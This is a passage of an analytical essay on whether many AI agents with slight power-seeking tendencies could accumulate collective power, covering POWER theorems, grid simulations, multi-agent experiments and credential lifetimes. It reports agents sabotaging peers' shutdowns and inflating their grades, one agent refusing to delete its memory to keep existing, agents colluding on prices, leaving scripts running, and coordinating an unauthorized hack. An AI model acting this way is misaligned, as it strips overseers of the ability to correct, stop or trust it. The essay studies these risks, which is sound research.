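The theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number c whatever their types and actions. In these games, the players' total POWER is at least c. It equals c exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could expect to do better by changing only its own strategy. The result follows because each player would earn at least as much from its best action as from what it actually does, and the players' actual earnings add up to c.

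An invented example illustrates the inequality. Two players share €100 of computing credit. If only one claims it, that player gets everything. If both or neither claim it, each gets €50. When neither claims, each could have gotten €100 by claiming, so their POWER adds up to €200. When only the first claims, its POWER is still €100, but the second could get at most €50 by claiming too, so the sum is €150. At the equilibrium, where both claim, each can get at most €50, and the sum is exactly €100.

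If the first player is an AI agent and the second is a person, the agent's first claim halves the person's POWER and leaves the agent's own unchanged. Stavrianos noted in the discussion of the post that playing better doesn't raise a player's own POWER but lowers what the others could get. This is the closest the theorems come to the Transfer premise, and it requires only that an agent claim something it could have left alone.

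The same game also shows why adding up POWER across many agents is misleading. Suppose a very large number of agents share the €100, divided equally among those who claim it. If each claims with probability p, their POWER adds up to about €100/p. That is €200 for agents that toss a coin and €196 for agents that claim 51% of the time, so a slight lean towards claiming reduces the total even though the agents collectively take no less. The total exceeds €100 because it counts the same credit several times, once for each agent that could have done better while the others kept behaving as they did.

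Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar complaint in the comments. He found it odd that everyone has more power when they all play worse, and suggested also measuring each player's share of the total. Turner saw no problem, because players who make mistakes give others the chance to profit. Both have a point, but Kokotajlo's matters more for the argument about small tendencies, because the agents in that argument are weak and so seldom at an equilibrium. For them, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the sum of their power.

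Another commenter thought the result rather obvious, since one player can gain from a fixed total only if another loses. Turner replied that he had expected the sum to stay constant and at first had not believed the theorem.

Stavrianos and Turner also suggested that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. The theorem doesn't quite show this, because it compares equilibria with everything else but doesn't cover what happens as players approach equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, suppose one player chooses at random and the other always plays scissors. The random player could win every time by switching to rock, while the other can't expect better than 0, so their best expected scores sum to 1. If the random player improves by switching to rock, it still has a best score of 1, but the scissors player could now win every time by switching to paper,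 so the sum rises to 2.

The wider principle, which Stavrianos and Turner call power-scarcity, is that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense in all kinds of games. They proved it only for constant-sum games. Stavrianos told a reader that they conjectured it for other games too, and strongly suspected a matching result for players who all receive the same reward. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, a follow-up from June 2021, still described the general link between players' alignment and the scarcity of POWER as a hypothesis. The theorem also covers only a single round, so players can't save anything for later. An office agent that finishes a useful task creates something new, so it isn't playing a constant-sum game. It comes closer to playing one when it competes for a fixed budget.

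### A person and an AI in a maze

Theorems about fixed pots don't cover the common case in which agents want different things. In October 2022, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, published simulations of that case. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI, and both move around a small grid. The human first learns the best way to pursue each of many randomly chosen goals while the AI moves at random. The human's behaviour then stays fixed while the AI learns its best response to it for each pair of goals. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than a person that the person's behaviour barely changes in the meantime.

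The programmers then calculated each agent's POWER for every arrangement of the two agents on the grid, averaging over all the pairs of goals. The human's POWER reflects that it still acts as it did before the AI arrived, which now works less well. If arrangements that are good for the AI are usually bad for the human, the correlation between their POWERs is negative.

Harris and his collaborators varied how similar the two agents' goals were. When the goals were always identical, both agents placed the same value on any given arrangement, as they must, since they collect the same rewards. When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the agents' POWERs on a grid of nine cells was about −0.5. For the cases in between, the researchers drew identical goals some of the time and unrelated goals the rest. The POWERs stopped conflicting only when the correlation between the goals reached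 about 0.2, though the exact figure depends on this way of mixing. Harris uses the term "instrumental misalignment by default" for this tendency of agents to want each other in worse positions even when their goals don't specifically conflict.

The agents could share a cell and walk through each other, but they still came into conflict because of how the simulation defined goals. Each goal assigned a random reward to every arrangement of both agents, so whenever the AI moved, the rewards available to the human changed. If each agent had cared only about its own position, neither would have affected the other. Agents whose goals concern the whole shared world, as these did, will often interfere with each other. An agent updating customer records for one firm and an agent paying invoices for another are much closer to having no effect on each other.

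Harris then moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells and kept their goals unrelated. When both agents cared mostly about the next step or so, the human's POWER was highest with the human at a junction and the AI stuck at a dead end. He also barred the two from occupying the same cell. This reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both then had a reason to avoid standing next to each other. It made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse, because the AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and those positions were among the worst for the human. The AI's option to trap the human appeared fairly abruptly as the agents became more patient. In the comments on the first post, Harris added that the AI preferred keeping its own options open to actually blocking the corridor, but still valued being able to block it.

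In Harris's single-agent simulations, a far-sighted agent's POWER was concentrated in a few central cells of the maze, while a short-sighted agent's was spread across many junctions. He took this as a hint that far-sighted agents would compete over the few good positions. An office agent whose task ends within the hour is closer to the short-sighted case, in which there were many good positions and physical contact made the agents get along better.

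These are small simulations, and Harris describes the conclusions as resting on "anecdotal examples" and not on a systematic study. He reported only a handful of the hundreds of experiments he and his collaborators ran. Each involved two agents on a grid, so they don't test how a crowd would behave. The AI was a perfect optimiser facing a human that couldn't adapt, which is nearly the opposite of a million weak agents facing people who can change the rules. The simulations also measured the value of each position averaged over goals, and an agent pursuing one particular goal might never go near the positions with the most POWER. They do establish that, in some environments, agents can end up competing because their goals are unrelated, even if neither goal is hostile.

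### How large the effect is

The theorems don't determine the size of the lean, so b and d have to be measured. The value of 0.04 implies a very large number of stray keys only because the example starts from a coin toss. Developers can train agents to cancel keys by default, and the same lean then adds far fewer stray keys. A product of 0.04 raises the odds of keeping a key by about 4%, whatever they were before. If agents would otherwise keep one key in a hundred, a million of them would keep about 10,400 instead of 10,000. The lean then accounts for 400 keys, compared with 10,000 in the coin-toss example. Chance alone would move the total by about 100, so the surplus would still be detectable in a large enough count.

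The office jobs in *Instrumental Choices* offer a rough check on the size of the tendency. Agents took a permitted shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in 1 of 210 when it was useless. If we model the agents as Boltzmann choosers with a strong habit of avoiding shortcuts, usefulness multiplied the odds of taking one by about 18, which corresponds to a product of about 2.9. That is a substantial effect, though the estimate rests on a single case when the shortcut was useless and concerns shortcuts that helped with the assigned task. The overall rate was low because the agents habitually avoided shortcuts, not because they were indifferent to usefulness. An agent with the same sensitivity but a weak habit would take useful shortcuts most of the time.

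The strength of optimisation, b, could also change quickly. If b grows tenfold while the advantage of keeping a key, d, stays the same, their product rises from 0.04 to 0.4 and the probability of keeping the key goes from 51% to 60%. Another tenfold increase takes it to 98%. On this model, a tendency that nobody could detect in one generation of agents might be nearly universal two generations later, with no change in their goals. This assumes that better agents act more reliably on small advantages, but the tests of real models haven't shown overreach rising steadily with ability. More capable agents might also notice the drawbacks of a stray key, which would make d negative.

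Researchers could estimate b by giving agents keys that differ only in how useful they would be for later work, recording how often the agents keep each kind, and fitting the Boltzmann formula to the results. A steep curve would mean that usefulness drives the choice, and a flat one that the agents are careless or well trained. Telling 51% from 50% takes about ten thousand runs even at two standard deviations, but this is feasible, since Biyani and colleagues recently ran 63,000 trials of stop orders.

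## When many small holdings amount to collective power

Suppose researchers did find a real instrumental tendency, and a million AI agents each ended up with slightly more than their tasks required. The agents' total holdings would grow, and their share of what everyone holds might grow too. The holdings might also become usable together to do something none of them could do alone. Pooling requires holdings that can be used together, but having more agents guarantees only a larger total.

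### Total, share and joint use

If each agent handles a budget of €1,000 and keeps 1% of it, a thousand agents handle €1 million and keep €10,000, while a million agents handle €1 billion and keep €10 million. The amount kept is a thousand times larger, but it is still 1% of the money the agents handle.

If agents keep 1% of every budget they handle, they end up with 0.02% of all the money in an economy when they handle 2% of budgets, and 0.5% when they handle half. That increase comes entirely from people's decisions to delegate more. Even if agents handled every budget, their share would stop at 1%, unless the money they kept accumulated from year to year or earned a return.

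How much a 1% share matters depends on whether its holders act together. Suppose a company has a million shareholders with one vote each, and AI agents cast 10,000 of those votes. If the agents decide separately and are as divided as everyone else, they hardly affect the result. If they vote as a bloc, they decide the result only when the other 990,000 votes split more evenly than about 50.5 to 49.5. A small share used jointly is therefore powerful mainly in close contests.

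### Four populations of a million agents

The table compares four invented populations. In the first, each agent has left one unused key behind. In the second, each has saved €1 for its owner, and in the third, each has saved €1 for itself. In the fourth, the agents can exchange messages and follow a common plan.

| Case | Who directs the use? | Can people take it back? | Can the pieces be combined? |
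|---|---|---|---|
| A million unused keys | Nobody, until someone finds one | Yes, if they know which keys exist | Only by someone who collects them |
| €1 saved for each of a million owners | Each owner | They already have it | Only if the owners agree |
| €1 saved by each agent for itself | Each agent separately | Usually, if a person or company controls the account | Only if the agents trade or cooperate |
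| Messages and a common plan | Whoever shapes the plan | Less easily, because agents can warn or replace one another | Yes |

Keys to different companies combine only when one leads to another, for instance when a key opens a server where an agent has left a second key. A human thief or an agent who followed such a chain could gain access to many systems.

Both savings cases involve a total of €1 million. In the first, people own all of it, so AI agents' share is zero. In the second, the money is split among a million agents, each of which buys a little computing time. Instances of one model might all want the same computing time and so become rivals. Even a goal they share, such as "finish my task", refers to a different task for each instance.

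Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Instances of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing one another's processes. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

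A truce between agents isn't always good for their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances held a contest over whose version performed best, and the losers dropped their users' instructions and left the program to the winner. Agents that can settle a dispute among themselves can also agree on a plan that none of their users chose.

Agents that can message each other don't necessarily combine what they have, even when they want the same result. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

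Cooperation may also add little when the work divides easily. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for software vulnerabilities together, using a shared forum, and they found 266. Agents working separately found 21 while processing about a quarter as much text. But roughly half of the 266 were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents had to search, and within those parts both groups found similar numbers relative to effort. Anthropic expects coordinated groups to outperform separate agents as agents get better at specialising.

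### When a group is an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group counts as an agent. On their account, the group as a whole must have beliefs and aims, and act on them in a reasonably coherent way. Adding up the members' opinions doesn't guarantee this coherence. Suppose three agents must decide whether to buy a server, and all agree to buy it only if it is both affordable and useful. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is affordable but useless, and the third thinks it is useful but too expensive. Two of the three then think the server is affordable and two think it is useful, but two vote against buying it. To avoid such contradictions, a group needs some organisation, such as a rule about which votes take precedence.

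A million agents with the same slight tendency have no such organisation, because nothing connects one agent's choice to another's. Copies of a model would presumably disagree less often than strangers would. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 of them picked the same name for their branch of the code. But acting alike doesn't make agents a group, just as a million thermostats set to 20 degrees don't become a collective agent by all switching on in the same cold spell.

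Agents can nevertheless gain joint power without forming a group agent. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product in a simulated market, each seeking its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. No seller could have kept the price up alone. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that agents that behave well individually can drift into collusion of this kind, and that audits of one agent at a time won't detect it.

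This is a clear example of how agents can use small positions together without being told to cooperate. But the profit goes to the selling agents' owners, so in a real market the customers would lose money to other people, not to AI systems.

### Power to act and power over people

Even a well-organised collective of agents could gain power without taking any from people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. The instrumental convergence thesis is about power-to, and one party can gain power-to without another losing any, as in Tarsney's example of the friends ordering a pizza. Bales concludes that inferring human disempowerment directly from AI empowerment confuses the two meanings.

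He then distinguishes three ways people could lose power. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Stray keys don't amount to any of these, although they might help someone bring one about.

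Bales thinks the severe forms are most plausible if AI systems have goals that cover long periods and large scales. A system with a modest job has modest needs and little reason to care how civilisation develops. Most office agents have modest jobs, which supports the view that their combined power stays small. But Bales adds in his notes that many systems with narrow goals could each use a little power over people, and together might incapacitate or disenfranchise them without any system aiming to. He also considers systems that each take a few resources and together leave people without enough, as plagues of locusts strip an area of its plants. He doesn't pursue these cases, because modelling so many interacting systems would take a paper of its own.

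Small holdings can add up without a common plan when they all draw on the same limited resource, such as the computing power in one data centre. If a million agents each keep a twentieth of a machine in a centre with 100,000 machines, together they take up half of its capacity. Keys to a million different companies don't add up in this way, because they don't draw on a shared resource. Even in the data centre, people could still evict the agents.

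Bales also mentions that if seizing control were easy enough, agents with narrow goals might sign a binding contract to seize it together and use it for every member's goal. He notes that this relies on strong assumptions about how much power the agents already have and how well they can coordinate. Agents with one spare key each have too little power to meet these assumptions.

### Control that nobody gains

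People can also lose control of something without any agent or group gaining it. Suppose agents have left 500 stray keys to a company's customer records, and the security team has a 99% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all 500 is below 1%, and on average five keys stay active. The company can't be sure who can read its records, and an intruder needs only one key. Scattered keys are harder for a collective to use together, but they also make it harder for the company to regain control.

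The company could instead cancel every key at once and issue new ones, but this would interrupt every legitimate program that relies on the old keys. Scattered access is therefore impossible to revoke only when the interruption would do more harm than the company is willing to accept. A small firm could probably tolerate an hour of interruption, while a hospital or a payment network might not.

Agents can also make a shared system useless to everyone, including themselves. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, the agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that shared a limited resource. Cooperative groups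 sustained the resource for all 12 rounds, while any uncooperative behaviour could cause a collapse within one to seven rounds. The researchers deliberately generated that behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often agents would defect unprompted.

Control over shutdown can disappear in the same way. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and lets people switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) uses a formal model to show that individually corrigible agents can become incorrigible as a group once they interact strategically. A much simpler mechanism would have the same effect. Suppose two agents each have orders to restart any program that stops responding, including each other. An operator who switches them off one after the other will find the first one running again, even though neither agent objects to shutdown or has gained anything.

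Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Pierucci and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind research agenda on the possibility that general intelligence emerges from many specialised agents working together. One concern in that agenda is that nobody can be held accountable for an outcome to which many agents each contributed a little.

### Agents that protect other agents

If AI agents kept one another from being switched off, people would find it harder to take anything back from them. In 2026, two teams tested whether agents would do this. Yujin Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz called the behaviour peer preservation. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of their study, describes tests in which an agent had to, for example, grade another agent's work, knowing that a low grade would lead to the other's shutdown. The agent found a record, in a file or a memory,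 of how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

Some agents protected their partners without being told to, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). They inflated a partner's grade, changed the setting that controlled its shutdown, or copied its files to a different server. Agents were more likely to protect partners with a good record.

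The rates are much less certain than the direction. The most striking rate comes from the news item *Berkeley Study*, which reports that Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown setting in 99.7% of trials. In the replication, which used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and partner, that model's results differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. Potter's team also got different results when they reran the model with the same settings, possibly because Google had changed it in the meantime. The replication's results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published ones.

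The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI partner. Fortune (2026) reports that Potter's team had suggested the models might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like AI solidarity. The comparison with humans favours the first explanation. Agents that protect anyone they are asked to judge are a problem for supervision, but they aren't siding with AI systems against people.

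Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford put agents from 17 models into groups. The agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site Golem.de. Their only instruction was to explore their surroundings, so they could not have been protecting an unfinished task, which is the most likely explanation of the experiments with maths problems.

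The behaviour was less common, however, when the threatened agent was a stranger or when the setting made shutdown look routine. An explicit ban reduced it but did not end it, and giving the agents an unrelated task stopped it almost completely. Since deployed agents nearly always have a task, the rate in ordinary work is probably far below 38.3%. The exception is an agent whose own task triggers the shutdown, because the rate rose again in that condition.

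Sabotage also became more common as groups grew, but this does not necessarily mean that the agents encouraged one another. If a run counts as sabotage whenever any member interferes, and each member does so independently 10% of the time, the rate is 19% for two agents and 34% for four. A test of whether agents influence one another would have to compare the observed rate with the rate expected if they acted independently.

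Neither study shows agents pooling resources. Agents in the Stuttgart and Oxford studies sometimes coordinated against a shutdown without being told to cooperate, but they had no money or access to combine, and they could not use their gains elsewhere. The results are more relevant to whether people can take holdings back. A company that relies on agents to supervise other agents may get inflated reports about the ones it should switch off.

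Stronger evidence of pooling comes from outside such tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Those agents cooperated without being told to, but their training may have prepared them for it. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports OpenAI's view that training had made them more likely to defer to other agents, because they had learned to carry out subtasks for a coordinating agent. Anderson also thinks agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have mostly brought together agents that were misbehaving anyway. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) points out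 that the evidence is also limited, because OpenAI could redact the report and automated analysis may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

Anderson's explanation of how such groups form is partly reassuring about agents with only slight instrumental tendencies. An agent looks for partners when it can't reach its goal with what it has, and the agents in July seem to have sought one another out mainly after getting stuck. An agent that has finished moving customer records and still has a working key isn't stuck, so it has little reason to look for other agents with keys. But an agent that got stuck on a later task would have a reason to look for keys that other agents had left behind, and it could use them without those agents' help.

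## What an agent keeps after its task ends

An agent can use a credential that another agent left behind only if the credential still works and the agent can find it. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten million tasks start every day, each takes ten minutes, and every agent takes one credential it doesn't need. If credentials stop working when the tasks end, about 69,000 unneeded credentials exist at any moment, one for each running agent, and that number doesn't grow over time. Agents that start afresh and leave nothing behind can't accumulate anything, however strong their tendency to take more than they need.

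By default, each instance of a language model starts afresh. Its work doesn't change the model, and what it learns during a task stays in the context window (the text the model can take in at once), which disappears when the session closes. A gain lasts only if something outside that window preserves it, such as a memory file, a credential, a running process, an account with money in it, or code and data that a later instance finds. A purpose that every instance shares can also outlast a task, but it doesn't preserve any gains by itself.

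### Memory files

A memory file contains notes that an agent writes in one session and its software loads into a later one. A note might record how long a company's tests take, or which folder holds a key.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, shows that products differ in what they keep after a task ends. Five command-line agents for everyday work, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, keep notes. Five other agents keep no memory and treat each task as independent. Four of these exist mainly to run benchmarks. The fifth, OpenHands, is popular for everyday work, but it only loaded instructions that it never wrote or updated itself. A comparison published six months later lists OpenHands as having persistent memory, so either the product or the definition of memory had changed.

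That comparison comes from *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which also tested Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. In all three, text that an agent wrote to its memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. A note in the user's personal file, rather than a project's file, appeared in every project. Deleting the file didn't fully remove the note, because the saved record of the session still contained a copy.

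Personal assistants keep more between sessions. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework for assistants that people reach through apps such as WhatsApp. It starts each session by loading files on the agent's persona, owner, long-term knowledge and background tasks (*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, 2026).

Only later instances that work for the same user or on the same project can use a memory file, so it does not connect forty instances that serve forty customers. The file usually lasts until somebody deletes it, but its notes can still go unread. *Memorix* (2026) tested 48 tasks, each linked to a history of earlier work, and some of the tasks never received that history.

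Agents sometimes resist losing their notes. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of personal agents. One researcher complained that an agent had published researchers' names and demanded that it delete its long-term memory file. The agent removed the names but refused to delete the file, replying that it would then "cease existing as a coherent agent". The researcher didn't own the agent or have authority over it, and an owner would probably want it to refuse, so the refusal isn't clear evidence of self-preservation, though it looks like it. A single conversation under pressure also can't show how often agents do this.

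### Credentials and running processes

A credential works until it expires, somebody cancels it, or somebody closes the account behind it. Until then, anyone with a copy can use it, even with no connection to the agent that left it, and several people or agents can use it at once. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, in which an AI agent running on an open-source attack framework found a leaked credential in public code and was copying data from a company's cloud storage within five minutes of starting its search.

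An agent can also start a program that keeps running after the agent has reported success. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent to write the current time into a file and watch whether the entry went stale. The agent launched two scripts that would run indefinitely and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version. In another trial, two agents instructed to answer each other kept talking for at least nine days, and one of them scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. The researchers were trying to cause endless loops, but they hadn't asked for permanent programs.

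A program that an agent leaves running usually has the permissions of the user whose agent started it. A time limit, a stop command or a restart of the machine can end it, though a scheduled job will normally start again. The coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) ends ordinary commands after 60 idle seconds or ten minutes in total. It moves long-running servers to the background, where it can list and stop them.

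Stop commands don't always work. In tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task while the process carried on, Codex CLI stopped its task cleanly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. When Claude Code resumed a saved session, it restored a scheduled task (which didn't fire during the test) but not the setting that governed what the agent could do without asking permission.

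Users often can't look up how a product handles these things. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which includes entries for memory and emergency stops. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries related to safety.

### Money, code and a shared purpose

Money and prepaid computing credits last until somebody spends them, the provider freezes the account or the credits lapse. Whoever controls the account can spend them only once, whereas a key still works after each use. Most agents spend from their users' accounts, though an agent could in principle pay its costs from its own income. Unlike a stray key, a rented computer that an agent leaves running costs somebody money every hour, which gives that person a reason to look for it.

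Code and data can reach more instances than any of these. According to *Memorix*, agents leave behind copies of files they have read, proposed code changes, intermediate results and tool output, which later sessions often read again. Instances of any model can read them if they work in the same place, and so can people. They last until somebody deletes them, and version control keeps the old versions even then. Help Net Security reports a test in which the security company GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated code repository. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including one that had been removed in the next version. In some runs, the instructions hadn't mentioned credentials.

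Unlike the other carriers, a shared purpose preserves only the direction of an agent's work. The tendencies that a model's instances share from training last until the developer replaces the model. An operator can also give successive instances the same instructions. In *Quine* (2026), a research system, an agent about to fill its context window replaces itself with a fresh instance that receives the same mission and open files.

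If instances shared only a purpose, they would accumulate nothing, because each would start where the first did. Leftover keys might accumulate without a shared purpose, but later instances would have little reason to use them. The combination is more worrying, because an instance could write down where a key is, and its successor could read the note and want the key for the same reason. The hidden notes in the support-ticket job of *Instrumental Choices* would have allowed something similar.

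### How lifetime determines the stock

The number of leftovers that exist at once follows from Little's law, a result from the mathematical study of queues:

stock = inflow × average lifetime

Suppose again that agents complete ten million tasks a day, and that 1% of the tasks leave a live credential. This adds 100,000 credentials a day. At any time, 100,000 are live if each lasts a day, and 36.5 million are live if each lasts a year.

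This follows from counting the days on which each credential is live. Over a thousand days, agents leave 100 million credentials, each live for 365 days, which makes 36.5 billion credential-days. Dividing by the thousand days gives an average of 36.5 million live credentials on any day. The law holds when inflow and average lifetime are steady over a long period, however much individual lifetimes vary. In the table, the inflow is ten million tasks a day multiplied by the share that leave a credential.

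| Average lifetime | Every task leaves one | 1% of tasks | 0.1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 69,000 | 690 | 69 |
| One day | 10 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 90 days | 900 million | 9 million | 900,000 |
| One year | 3.65 billion | 36.5 million | 3.65 million |

If agents leave a credential behind in one task out of a thousand and each credential lasts a year, about fifty times as many will be active at any moment as if agents did the same number of tasks, left a credential after every one, and each lasted ten minutes. Halving the lifetime reduces the number of active credentials as much as halving the rate at which agents leave them. It is probably also easier, because an administrator can often change the lifetime in a setting, while the rate depends on how a developer trained the model.

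A few long-lived credentials can make up nearly all of the stock. Suppose that 99 in every 100 credentials last an hour and the other lasts three years. The average lifetime is then about 11 days, and the stock is about 1.1 million, more than 99% of which are three-year credentials. Shortening the one-hour credentials to a minute would barely change the total.

An expiry date limits how many valid credentials can accumulate, even if nobody revokes old ones. If every credential expires within 90 days and 100,000 are issued each day, at most nine million can be valid at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends credentials that expire in minutes and permissions for one task at a time.

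Automatic renewal removes the limit that expiry puts on access. *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (2025) describes how the American physics laboratory handles jobs that scripts submit without a person present. To keep these jobs running, a service holds a long-lived credential for each script and obtains a new token when the old one expires. This makes sense for a job somebody needs, but the service would presumably also keep renewing the token for a job everyone had forgotten.

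Companies also have reasons to avoid short credential lifetimes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* ("NHIs" are non-human identities, the accounts that software uses to log in) reports a survey of more than 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. In the survey, 92% did not replace machine credentials every 90 days, for fear of breaking something. The fear has some basis. One network administrator blamed a major outage on an AI agent that was using an expired credential, which nobody noticed until systems failed.

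### What companies find when they look

That administrator was answering a survey by 1Password, which sells password-management software. *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the survey covered 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms, and that 40% of the developers said they gave agents access that stays live after the task ends.

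Arrakis Security, which sells security to companies that use agents, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. Nineteen percent, which may include some of the same agents, used keys that never expire. The figures come from Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, which adds that some agents run only monthly or quarterly, so 60 idle days don't prove that an agent has been forgotten. Such schedules are a less likely explanation for 180 idle days. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents, because these agents accepted requests without checking who sent them.

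A company could have 76% of its agents dormant without forgetting most of the agents it creates. Suppose it creates 100 agents a month, deletes 90 of them after a month and forgets the other ten at once. After three years it has 450 enabled agents, of which 340, or about 76%, have been idle for more than two months. The share is high because the forgotten agents accumulate, even though they are only one in ten of those created. A high share of dormant agents is therefore weak evidence of widespread carelessness, though those agents do still have access.

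*AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that another security company, Token Security, examined chatbots that could take actions and found that 65.4% had never been used but still had live credentials. All three companies profit if customers worry about such numbers, and their customers may not be typical. But companies plausibly do lose track of agents. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time list of their agents, and 8% had no list at all.

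Research on software credentials in general suggests that they last a long time. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about ten million websites for keys exposed by mistake and confirmed that 1,748 still worked. Older copies of the pages showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average, and some for five years. Within two weeks of the researchers writing to the owners, half of the keys had disappeared from the websites, but owners had cancelled only about 26%. After 172 days, 660 of the 1,175 keys under observation still worked. Nothing suggests that AI agents left any of these keys.

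The 12-month average contains two opposing errors. Demir and colleagues looked backwards from keys that were still live. This overstates lifetimes because it misses keys that owners had cancelled quickly, but it also understates them because each key was measured before its end. The errors cancel if the chance of removal is the same every month. About 10% of the keys disappeared in the first month. A constant rate of 10% a month would mean an average lifetime of ten months, so 12 months seems about right for keys whose owners get no warning.

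The number of live keys is also a poor measure of how much power they give. The 119 working GitHub keys together opened 9,720 repositories, but one opened 3,496 and some opened none. Most of the power in a stock of 36.5 million credentials might come from a few thousand of them.

Companies create new accounts for software as well as new credentials. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) tracked one large organisation's accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud for about a year. About 11,000 software accounts had permissions at the start, and about 20,000 more appeared or became active again during the year. By Little's law, the total would stay near 11,000 only if accounts lasted about six and a half months on average. If the organisation removed none, the total would reach about 31,000 by the end of the year.

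### Neglect without a tendency

Human neglect can explain all of these figures, even if no agent was inclined to keep anything. People set up agents or accounts, gave them access and lost interest. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, said of unused agents that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". Itamar Apelblat, the chief executive of Token Security, thinks companies treat agents as disposable experiments, and compares the result to the forgotten service accounts of earlier software.

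They are therefore good evidence for Persistence but no evidence for Tendency. Someone could drop the Tendency premise and argue that neglect adds up, and it might leave just as many live credentials. But that argument has a weaker conclusion. No agent would try to defend access that people had merely forgotten, and it is hard to say that AI systems hold this access at all, since a dormant agent does nothing with its key. As in the earlier example of the 500 stray keys, the company would lose control that no AI system gained. Expiry dates and an accurate list of agents would solve most of the problem.

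Neglect still helps the original argument, because it prolongs whatever a slight tendency adds. In the earlier example of the Boltzmann chooser, a slight tendency raised the number of keys that agents kept from 10,000 to 10,400 per million tasks. At ten million tasks a day, that adds 4,000 keys a day. The extra stock is 4,000 keys if each lasts a day and 1.46 million if each lasts a year. But neglect prolongs the other keys as well, so the tendency accounts for just under 4% of the stock in both cases. If keys last a year, the total stock is about 38 million, almost all of it due to forgetfulness.

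A slight tendency could matter far more if it affected how long agents keep access instead of how often they leave it behind. Suppose agents leave behind 100,000 credentials a day that expire after a day, but keep 1% of them valid for a year through renewals. After a year, 365,000 of the renewed credentials would be live, more than three times as many as all the others. They would probably also be among the most useful.

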